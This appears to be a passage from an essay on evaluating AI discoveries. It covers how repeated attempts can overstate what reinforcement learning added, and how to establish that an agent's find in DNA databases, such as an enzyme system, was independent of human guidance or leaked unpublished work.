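Even then, the result on a single problem could be misleading. Suppose the copy from before RL has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof in each attempt, and the copy from after RL has a one-in-a-thousand chance. With 10,000 attempts each, the first would succeed about 1% of the time and the second almost always. RL would seem to have created an ability that the earlier copy already had in a weak form. The researchers would need to compare the copies on many unsolved problems and report the failures as well as the successes.

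### Establishing that a discovery is independent

Showing that a discovery is independent is harder when the result is an observation rather than a proof. Suppose agents search public DNA databases and find an enzyme system that no paper has described, but a research team then objects that it had already found the system and had discussed its unpublished work with the same model.

There are at least three possible explanations. The agents may have found the system independently, since anyone searching the same databases could find it. People may have directed the agents towards a promising group of enzymes. Or the team's information may have reached the model, for example through later training on users' conversations. The DNA sequences would be the same in all three cases, so examining the enzyme system cannot show which explanation is correct.

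The instructions that people gave the agents, a complete log of the search, and the dates of the model's training data would help show whether the agents found the system without the team's information. Researchers could also give the same databases and general instructions to a model whose training ended before the team shared its work. If that model found the system too, it would show that a model can do so without that information, though it would not prove that the original agents did.
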